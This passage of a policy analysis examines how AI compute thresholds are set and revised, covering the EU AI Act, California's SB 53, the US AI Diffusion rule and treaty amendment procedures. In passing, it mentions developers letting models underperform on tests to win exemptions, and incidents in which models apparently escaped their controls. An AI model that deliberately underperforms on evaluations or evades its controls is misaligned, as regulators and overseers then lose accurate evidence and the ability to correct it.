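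A formula can instead tie the threshold to a published measure of progress. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes proposals to state thresholds in effective compute, which adjusts the number of operations for improvements in training methods. A law could specify 10^25 operations at 2023 efficiency, much as economists state prices in a given year's dollars. If efficiency improved 3-fold a year, a model trained in 2025 would reach that threshold with about 1.1 × 10^24 actual operations.

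Effective compute is closer to what regulators care about than a raw compute count, but much harder to measure. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, every useful threshold involves a compromise of this kind. Heim and Koessler think a standard basket of benchmarks could one day make effective compute the "GDP per capita" of AI performance. For now they advise regulators not to use effective compute, because researchers have not agreed on a test and outsiders might need confidential information to check the result. If the formula relied on benchmarks, a developer could also train its model to do badly on them.

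A relative threshold moves with the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* describes how one could work. At the start of each three-month period, the regulator identifies the model trained with the most compute so far. For the next three months, the rule applies to any model trained with at least a tenth as much, including one that sets a new record. A developer planning a longer run cannot know exactly what the threshold will be when the run ends. But the record can only rise, so a model planned below the threshold should stay below it, unless the regulator finds that it overestimated the record.

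#### Two years under three rules

Suppose the largest training run uses 5 × 10^26 operations today, and that number grows fivefold each year. The table compares a fixed threshold, a relative threshold set at a tenth of the largest run, and an indexed threshold that falls to a third of its value each year to keep pace with gains in algorithmic efficiency.

| | Today | After one year | After two years |
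|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run | 5 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 1.25 × 10^28 |
| Fixed threshold | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Relative threshold | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.25 × 10^27 |
| Indexed threshold | 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 |

After two years the relative threshold is about 1,100 times as high as the indexed one. Because efficiency has improved 9-fold, a model trained at that point with 2 × 10^24 operations is as capable as one trained with 1.8 × 10^25 operations today. Only the indexed threshold covers it, although every threshold except the relative one would cover an equally capable model today.

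The indexed threshold achieves this by covering many more developers. A run of 1.1 × 10^24 operations would cost about $400,000 in 2026, according to Heim and Koessler's estimates of computing costs. Some university departments could afford that, and the regulator would have to deal with all of them.

Drafters therefore have to decide what a threshold is for before choosing the rule for revising it. A relative threshold suits a regime meant to spot whatever is new at the frontier early, while a threshold indexed to efficiency suits one meant to catch a known dangerous ability.

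#### How many models a relative threshold would cover

In their April 2025 forecast, Kumar and Manning also estimated how many new models would come within a factor of ten of the largest run each year.

| Year | New models above 10^25, implied by the median totals | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run, median | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 22 | 14 | 7 to 25 |
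| 2026 | 32 | 15 | 6 to 29 |
| 2027 | 40 | 16 | 7 to 31 |
| 2028 | 48 | 15 | 7 to 35 |

A steady number of models helps a regulator plan its staffing, but the forecast intervals are wide. An office that hired enough people for 15 models might have to handle 30. Kumar and Manning also applied their method to past years. The actual numbers from 2020 to 2023 were 7, 19, 16 and 11, which were all within the method's intervals but varied much more than the forecast medians.

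Those medians also stay steady largely because of the method. Kumar and Manning assume that developers will keep dividing compute between large and small models in roughly the same proportions as before. For every year from 2025, they also draw the largest model's share of all training compute from the same range, 5 to 50 per cent. At most two developers could train a model of that size if the share were 50 per cent, and at most twenty if it were 5 per cent. If one company pulled far ahead, the number of models near the frontier would drop, even if the others were still building powerful systems.

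#### Who controls the reference point

If the threshold is set at a tenth of the record, one company could raise it deliberately with a single very large run. Taking the record from 5 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^27 would raise the threshold from 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26, and every model below that would no longer be covered, including the company's own smaller models. A wasteful run or an exaggerated report would have the same effect. The regulator could reduce this risk by averaging the largest runs of several developers, or by limiting how much the threshold can rise in one quarter.

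Publishing the threshold would also reveal a commercial secret. Anyone who saw a threshold of 1.25 × 10^27 could multiply it by ten to learn the size of the leader's latest run. Rounding the threshold to the nearest power of ten would hide most of this information, but the threshold would then change less often and in larger jumps.

Distance from the frontier can also be measured in time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses a 12-month threshold to define which systems need audits, though it acknowledges that such thresholds have problems. If training compute grows 5-fold a year, the largest run of 12 months ago is a fifth the size of today's. If growth slowed to 2-fold, it would be half the size, so the same 12 months would cover a narrower range of models. The paper recommends that any threshold written into law be open to change.

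A capability threshold can be relative too. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes one for AI that speeds up a company's own progress. The company's rate of progress is the gain in capability between two of its models divided by the time between them. The company crosses the threshold if this rate is at least five times a baseline rate and the models are at least three months apart. For example, if the baseline is 10 points a year on some test and a company's new model scores 20 points higher than its model from four months earlier, the company is progressing at 60 points a year. This is six times the baseline, so the company has crossed the threshold.

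A company that released a model every two months could never meet the three-month condition. The proposal therefore compares the newest model with the most recent one that is at least three months older. Ideally it would use the dates on which training finished, because a company can choose its release dates to suit itself.

### Several criteria and individual exceptions

Some laws limit the damage from an outdated compute threshold by adding a second criterion. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations only if the computing also cost more than $100 million. As chips get cheaper, $100 million buys more operations, so a cost test works like a compute threshold indexed to hardware progress. Heim and Koessler's estimates imply that $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 2024 and that this amount would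 grow about 1.4-fold each year. Such a test protects small developers, but the threshold rises much more slowly than the compute used to train frontier models.

A firm knows its own costs and revenue, so it can usually predict whether it will meet such criteria, and it can plan to avoid them. When a law joins criteria with "and", a firm needs to stay below only one of them, as Nvidia did when it slowed the A800's connections. Joining them with "or" prevents this but covers more harmless models. Developers might also divide training between several companies. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites proposals to monitor computing below the threshold for signs of this.

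The AI Act's presumption is rebuttable, and the Commission can also designate smaller models, so it can correct its threshold one model at a time. A developer seeking an exemption has to compare its model with the most advanced ones, so the standard for exemption changes as those models improve, even though the number is fixed. A model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations would have rivalled the leaders in early 2024, but the developer of a new model trained with that much compute might now be able to show that it doesn't. Heim and Koessler read the Act's definition as referring to a moving frontier, which implies that the Commission should keep raising the number too.

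This arrangement is more predictable for firms above the threshold than below it, where the Commission could designate a model at any time. It also gives developers who want an exemption a reason to let their models underperform in tests. The regulator's workload grows with the number of models above the threshold, and a small office could spend most of its time on exemption requests for harmless models while missing a dangerous small one. But the requests also provide useful evidence. If nearly every developer with a model between 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 operations wins an exemption, the Commission should raise the threshold for everyone.

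### The AI Diffusion rule

The US government's AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 tied a threshold partly to open models, which anyone can download. The rule, written by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), required a licence to export the parameters of certain closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. According to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), it covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations but exempted any that were less powerful than the most powerful open model. The law firm expected BIS to raise the 10^26 figure over time.

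The exemption makes sense for an export control, because keeping a closed model from a rival achieves little if the rival can download a better one. BIS considered training compute a reasonable proxy for performance, so the working threshold was 10^26 operations or the compute of the most powerful open model, whichever was higher. The largest known open model at the time, Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama, was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so the exemption had no effect yet. If someone had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, closed models trained with less would have become exempt.

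A single publisher, perhaps a Chinese one, could therefore have loosened American export controls. Comparing models by compute also ignored differences in efficiency, so a closed model as efficient as the small Llama that beat Falcon could have escaped control because of a weaker open model.

The rule also set one limit as a percentage. Approved data-centre operators could fine-tune a controlled model outside a group of allied countries if this took no more than 25 per cent of the operations used in the original training, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text. A percentage does not need revising as models grow, but it permits more fine-tuning for larger models. For a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, the limit would have allowed 1.25 × 10^26 operations of fine-tuning, which is more than the number of training operations at which a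 new model became controlled.

BIS had to balance stability against flexibility. According to the rule's preamble, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the underlying law requires regulations to be "transparent, predictable, and timely" and to have "the flexibility to be adapted". BIS said in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* that a three-year roadmap would give industry predictability, but it declined to set chip quotas for later years because the technology and security needs were changing.

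Most of the rule's requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025. Before then, BIS under the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officers not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The exemption for models weaker than the best open one was therefore never tested in practice.

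### Older models that remain dangerous

Relative thresholds have a serious drawback when a model's danger does not depend on how it compares with the frontier. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is still dangerous after a competitor trains a larger one. In the two-year example, a model trained today with 10^26 operations starts above the relative threshold but falls below it within a year.

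The same drawback applies to new models. After two years, the relative threshold would exempt a model trained with just under 1.25 × 10^27 operations. Given the 9-fold gain in efficiency, matching that model's capability with today's methods would take about 1.1 × 10^28 operations, more than 20 times today's largest run. A regulator that set its threshold only by the frontier would therefore exempt models far more capable than the ones that first worried it.

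A defender of relative thresholds could reply that testers have already examined the older models, that hospitals and banks have had time to prepare for them, and that anyone may by then be able to download one just as good. This reply is reasonable for models in which testers found nothing alarming, but not for an ability against which there is still no good defence, or for new models that nobody has tested.

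Drafters can solve the problem of older models by using the relative threshold only to decide which models enter the regime. A model would leave only when the regulator released it, after considering its test results, how widely people use it and what defences exist. On Kumar and Manning's median forecast, about 60 models would enter between 2025 and 2028, while 142 would cross a fixed threshold of 10^25. The regulator could quickly release any models in the regime that proved harmless.

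A second, lower threshold should cover new models that fall below the relative threshold. It would impose a lighter duty, such as notifying the regulator and taking a short set of tests for listed dangers. The regulator would base this lower threshold on the least compute known to produce each danger, and reduce it whenever a smaller model showed the same ability. Because the lower threshold would apply to many small developers, a public institute should run the tests and pay for them.

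If a treaty instead used a relative threshold as a limit, banning any run more than twice the size of the largest existing one and recalculating the figure once a year, it would restrict how fast training runs could grow. Starting from 5 × 10^26 operations, the largest run after two years could be at most 2 × 10^27, compared with 1.25 × 10^28 if compute grew 5-fold a year without the limit. Capability would still advance, because 2-fold growth in compute and 3-fold gains in efficiency would increase effective compute 6-fold a year, compared with 15-fold without the limit. Governments that wanted to prevent a particular capability would need a limit that fell as efficiency improved.

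## Who may change the number, and how quickly

The European Commission has had the power to change the AI Act's compute threshold since August 2024. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have done so, although France, Germany and some experts had asked for an update. Besides a good formula or review interval, a regime therefore needs someone with the authority and a reason to change the number, and a procedure that finishes before the new number is out of date.

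### The European Union's unused power

Article 51(3) of the Act, in the text the European Commission published in 2026, requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators. It makes both kinds of change by delegated act, a rule it adopts itself to change details of a law without a new vote on the whole law.

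The European Commission's *Article 97* sets out the steps for changing the number. The Commission consults experts named by each member state, adopts the act, and sends it to the European Parliament and to the Council, where national governments vote. Either institution can object within three months and can extend that period by another three. Under the EU treaties, an objection needs a majority of all members of the Parliament or a qualified majority of governments, so France and Germany could not block a new number alone. If both institutions say early that they will not object, the act can take effect sooner. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts.

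Once the Commission has adopted a new number, the remaining steps take six months at most. The delay has come before adoption. In spring 2025 Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said that many models had probably passed the threshold, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute, according to Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*. Regnier said that the threshold should change over time but did not say whether it should rise or fall.

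Companies and some governments wanted the threshold raised. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, asked for 10^26, ideally before developers' duties began on 2 August 2025. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher number to reduce the burden on local firms. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief governments in September 2025 and preferred to keep the question out of its wider effort to simplify the EU's digital rules.

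*EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported, citing an internal note, that a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April, however, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update and that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 in the coming months. In July, the EU amended other parts of the Act but did not change the threshold.

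The Commission has a reasonable case for waiting. It gained the power to fine developers only in August 2026, and a stable threshold makes the first year of enforcement easier. Raising the threshold just after the break-in at Hugging Face would also have been hard to defend in public. But Article 51(3) sets no date for a review and does not require the Commission to explain why it leaves the threshold unchanged.

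An earlier EU law required the Commission to define hormone-disrupting chemicals by delegated act before 14 December 2013. The Commission missed the deadline, Sweden sued, and in December 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law. The Commission did not adopt the criteria until 2017, so even a deadline and a court ruling did not produce quick action. A government that sued over the AI threshold would have a weaker case, because it would first have to prove that an update was "necessary".

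### What the Commission can do in the meantime

Until the number changes, the Commission can exempt a model above the threshold or designate one below it. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a designated developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new and detailed reasons. By then, some developers can probably argue that their model is no longer at the frontier.

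The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the strictest category and keep it up to date, though it may withhold trade secrets. A complete list would let outsiders count how many models cross the threshold each year, which is one of the simplest ways to tell whether the threshold is outdated.

A scientific panel of independent experts can flag models that the threshold misses. The European Commission's *Article 90* lets the panel send a "qualified alert", with the relevant facts and its reasons, when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the strictest category. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), an unofficial copy of the panel's rules, adds that at least a simple majority of members must agree. The panel has 60 members, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026),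 so an alert needs at least 31 votes.

An alert allows the Commission to investigate but does not require it to. It can demand documents from the developer and evaluate the model if these are insufficient. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

The protein-design model ESM3 would be a good test of this route. The panel could formally present to the Commission the researchers' case for placing ESM3 in the strictest category, and the Commission could then designate the model.

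The Commission, however, appointed the panel's members only in June 2026, ten months after developers' duties began. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the members have contributed questions to the requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents in which models escaped their controls. In November they discussed how to begin work on evaluations, cyber risk, weapons and loss of control. The Commission's account of that meeting does not mention an alert or the compute threshold.

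Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, defends the Act's ability to keep pace by pointing to the panel and to rules that cover a model's whole life, Arab 48 reports. Her argument is strongest when only a few unusual models need exemptions. If dozens of ordinary models pass 10^25, exempting them would be slower than raising the threshold.

### California's yearly recommendation

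California's SB 53 sets a schedule for reviewing its thresholds, which the EU's Article 51(3) does not. Every year the state's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether and how to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The review therefore covers both the $500 million revenue threshold and the compute threshold of 10^26 operations. According to Lawfare, the department has to consider new capabilities, safety research and international norms.

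The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says that the reports begin in 2027 and links them to the problem of efficient models. For example, it notes that DeepSeek's models fell below 10^26 operations, even though they were far easier to hijack in US government tests than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The department cannot change the definitions itself. An analysis by the California Assembly describes the department's role as offering guidance, which legislators are free to ignore. The vetoed SB 1047 would have had a state agency update the definition by regulation every year, with a board's approval, according to LegiPlex's summary.

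California's procedure leaves the decision to elected legislators, but it is slow. Suppose the department recommends a new threshold in January 2027, the legislature passes a bill in September and the governor signs it in October. The change would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, by which time frontier training compute would have grown about 5-fold. Legislators can make a bill effective immediately, but only with a two-thirds vote. New York and Illinois use the same threshold, so they would also have to amend their laws to keep the three states aligned.

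In their November 2026 report on California's law, Ziosi and colleagues explain why legislators might accept some delay. Acting too early may entrench rules that do not work, though waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The evidence that developers disclose under SB 53 is meant to inform later laws. They add that early choices, including which companies the law covers, will shape for years how California manages risk.

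That evidence will help the yearly review, but it comes mostly from developers above the threshold, so the department would also need to commission tests of smaller models. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, written from a free-market perspective, also says the law's value will depend on whether the state keeps its definition up to date. The yearly report at least makes it harder for legislators to overlook whether the definition is current.

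### Five international procedures

An international body usually has less freedom than the European Commission, because states guard their right to refuse new obligations. Existing agreements show how much of that right states have given up for speed.

| Procedure | Who decides | A real case | What a dissenting state may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary treaty amendment | Each state, by ratifying | Nuclear material convention: almost 11 years | Stay out of the amendment |
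| Montreal Protocol adjustment | All parties, by a special majority if consensus fails | Faster phase-out of refrigerants: about 14 months | Comply or leave the treaty |
| Tacit acceptance at the International Maritime Organization | Two-thirds of the governments voting | Ship security rules: under 19 months | Object and remain exempt |
| Change to the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists | Nobody objects, or the parties vote | Novichok nerve agents: almost 20 months | Force a vote, then comply or leave |
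| Wassenaar Arrangement | All members, by consensus | Lists normally revised once a year | Block the change |

#### Ordinary amendment

In an ordinary amendment, states agree on a new text that binds only those that ratify it. In July 2005 the parties to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material agreed to extend its protection to material that stays inside one country. The amendment needed ratification by two-thirds of them and took effect in May 2016. A state loses nothing by waiting, and even a government that favours an amendment may take years to get it through parliament. Ordinary amendment is a sensible way to create new duties, but a compute threshold would be useless long before enough states had ratified it.

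#### Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can adjust the timetable for chemicals it already controls without ratification, but adding new chemicals requires it. Proposed adjustments must circulate six months before a meeting. If the parties cannot reach consensus, two-thirds of those voting can decide, provided that this includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The decision binds all parties six months after the UN Secretary-General, the treaty's depositary, notifies them.

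In March 2007, governments submitted proposals to speed up the phase-out of HCFCs, a group of refrigerants. That September, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to bring it forward by ten years, and the change took effect in May 2008. They decided by consensus, as they have with other adjustments, although the possibility of a vote probably makes compromise easier.

To add a new group of chemicals, the HFCs, the parties had to use an amendment, which each state could decline to ratify. They agreed on the amendment in 2016, and it took effect in 2019. The distinction between adjustments and amendments suits AI well, because states could adjust an agreed compute threshold by vote but require ratification for new duties, such as a move from notification to a ban.

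#### Tacit acceptance

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, treats a government's silence on a proposed change as consent. Its 1974 safety convention introduced this rule because too few governments had accepted the amendments to the previous convention, adopted between 1966 and 1973, for them to take effect. Governments now adopt most technical changes by a two-thirds vote and set a deadline for objections. A government that objects is exempt from the change. The change fails if more than a third of governments object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage.

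After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments used this procedure to adopt new security rules for ships and ports in December 2002. The rules took effect in July 2004, about 18 months later. That is close to the minimum, because the convention normally requires at least a year for objections and then six months before the change takes effect.

Tacit acceptance helps only after a proposal has won the vote. In October 2025, governments were due to vote under a similar procedure on a carbon price for ships. The United States opposed it and threatened supporters with measures such as visa restrictions and port fees. Governments then voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision by a year.

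#### The Chemical Weapons Convention's lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. After a state proposes a change to the list, the head of the convention's organisation has 60 days to evaluate it, and the Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the council supports the change and no party objects within another 90 days, the change is approved and takes effect 180 days after the parties receive notice. The four periods add up to 420 days, or about 14 months.

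The first additions took longer. In March 2018 attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed listing two families of these chemicals in October 2018, and Russia then made a rival proposal. The council endorsed the first proposal in January 2019, but a single objection was enough to send it to the annual conference of all parties. The conference adopted both proposals, Russia's in a revised form, by consensus in November 2019. They took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack.

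The delay was less harmful than it sounds, because the convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. The lists mainly determine what states must declare and what inspectors check. An AI agreement could likewise require states to report any model they know has a listed dangerous capability, whatever its training compute. An outdated threshold would then weaken routine checks, but a government that concealed a known danger would still be breaking the agreement.

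#### Consensus in the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, can change its lists only if all 42 members agree. One of them, Russia, has blocked many proposals since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. When members do agree on a change, each applies it through its own law.

Other members have worked around it. In September 2024 the United States introduced its own controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment, and exempted exports to countries with equivalent rules. This lets willing states act quickly, but the common list gradually loses its value. An AI body that included both the United States and China would face the same danger if either could veto any number.

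### A model clause

The draft below combines a Montreal-style vote with the IMO's right to object. It applies to thresholds that trigger notification, testing or a meeting. The numbers are illustrative.

| Element | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Treaty | The treaty states the purpose of each threshold, the duties it triggers, a duty to report known dangerous models of any size, and this procedure. Parties change these only by ratified amendment |
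| Annex | The annex contains the thresholds, the rules for counting compute and the approved tests |
| Proposal | Every six months the secretariat publishes its evidence and proposes a new value or no change. Any party may propose an alternative within 30 days |
| Vote | Parties vote within 45 days of the secretariat's proposal. A change needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of the states whose developers train covered models. If no vote takes place, the secretariat's proposal stands |
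| Start | The new value applies 90 days after the secretariat's proposal |
| Range | No value may change by more than a factor of 5 at once, or 30 in two years, without a ratified amendment |
| Objection | A party that objects before the start date keeps the old value and publishes its reasons. Other parties may apply the new value to its models in their own markets |
| Emergency | If institutes in two states find a listed danger in a model below the threshold, the secretariat may lower the threshold at once for 120 days. The old value then returns unless the parties confirm the change |

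The deadlines are based on how fast the technology advances. With a proposal every six months and a 90-day delay, the evidence behind a threshold could be nine months old before the next value replaces it. At recent rates, frontier training compute grows about 3.3-fold in that time, slightly more than the factor of 3 assumed to be tolerable in the earlier example. The secretariat should therefore propose a value suited to the middle of the coming period rather than to the day it makes the proposal.

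The counting rules belong in the annex because a change to them can have the same effect as a change to the number. The industry submission proposing a threshold of 10^26 also included a request that the Commission stop counting compute used to generate synthetic data. That change alone would have taken the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example out of the strictest category.

Suppose the annex requires a short set of safety tests for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. On 1 March, institutes in two countries report that a model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations can break into well-protected software. The secretariat lowers the threshold to that level the same week, and developers of similar models have to put them through the tests. The parties then have about four months to decide whether to keep the new threshold. Under the chemical weapons timetable, the same change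 could take until late April of the following year, even if nobody objected.

American drug law has a similar emergency power. The attorney general can place a new drug in the most restrictive category for two years, and extend this once by a year, while officials complete the usual studies. The draft clause allows emergency changes only to lower the threshold, because a threshold that is too low for four months causes unnecessary tests, while a hasty increase could let a dangerous model go untested.

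### Objections to the clause

#### Power moves away from parliaments

A parliament that ratified this clause would accept future numbers it had not seen. In a similar case in 2006, an American federal appeals court ruled that decisions by the Montreal Protocol's parties on exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide, were not law that American courts could enforce. It said a different reading would raise serious constitutional questions about letting an international body make domestic law. Congress would therefore probably have to authorise an American agency to adopt each new AI threshold.

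The range in the clause partly addresses this objection, because parliaments would approve the purpose, the duties and the maximum change in advance. That maximum, a factor of 30 in two years, leaves room for the 25-fold growth expected at the frontier but would prevent the parties from turning a rule for a few large developers into one for every university. A parliament could also instruct its government to object within the 90 days.

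That is a short time, and a legislature in recess might miss it. Even so, legislatures give up only a little control when the threshold triggers only tests and meetings. Many parliaments would find the loss of control unacceptable if crossing the threshold meant a ban, so the clause should not apply to thresholds that trigger bans.

#### A majority could bind a leading AI state

Who can change the number depends on which states train covered models. If only the United States and China do, the required majority of those states is both of them, so each has a veto. If three other countries begin training covered models, those three could outvote the United States and China. The right to object would then protect the two, as the IMO's rule protects a country with a large fleet.

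An objection would still weaken the regime. If the parties lowered the threshold from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25 and the United States objected, American developers would not have to report models between those values at home. Other parties could demand the tests before such models entered their markets, but they would learn nothing about models that American companies used only internally.

A stricter clause would not solve this, because no vote can give inspectors access to a laboratory if its government refuses. The United States could leave the agreement, or press other governments before the vote, as it did over the carbon price for ships. An objection is better than a withdrawal, because after objecting the United States would still comply with the old value and share its incident reports. A new limit on training, however, should require the consent of every state able to exceed it, because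 China would be unlikely to respect a lower limit from which American developers were exempt.

#### Every review invites lobbying

Companies have a lot to gain from a higher threshold. On Kumar and Manning's median forecasts for the end of 2028, the increase requested in the industry submission would exempt about half the models. Under the draft clause, an increase of that size would need at least two decisions six months apart, giving the secretariat time to see the effects of the first.

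Frequent reviews give lobbyists more opportunities. They also favour companies that can afford a permanent office near the secretariat over small developers and public-interest groups. Because the secretariat's proposal stands if nobody votes, lobbyists would shift some of their pressure from governments to the secretariat's staff. The parties should therefore publish every submission and bar staff from holding shares in AI companies. The German register is a useful precedent because it makes the request for 10^26 public, although the text of the submission does not name its author.

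The EU's experience suggests that companies lobby whether or not a law schedules a review. If no review is scheduled, companies that benefit from the existing threshold only need to persuade the Commission to do nothing. At a scheduled review, the secretariat has to publish its reasons if it keeps the threshold, and those companies' opponents know in advance when to object.
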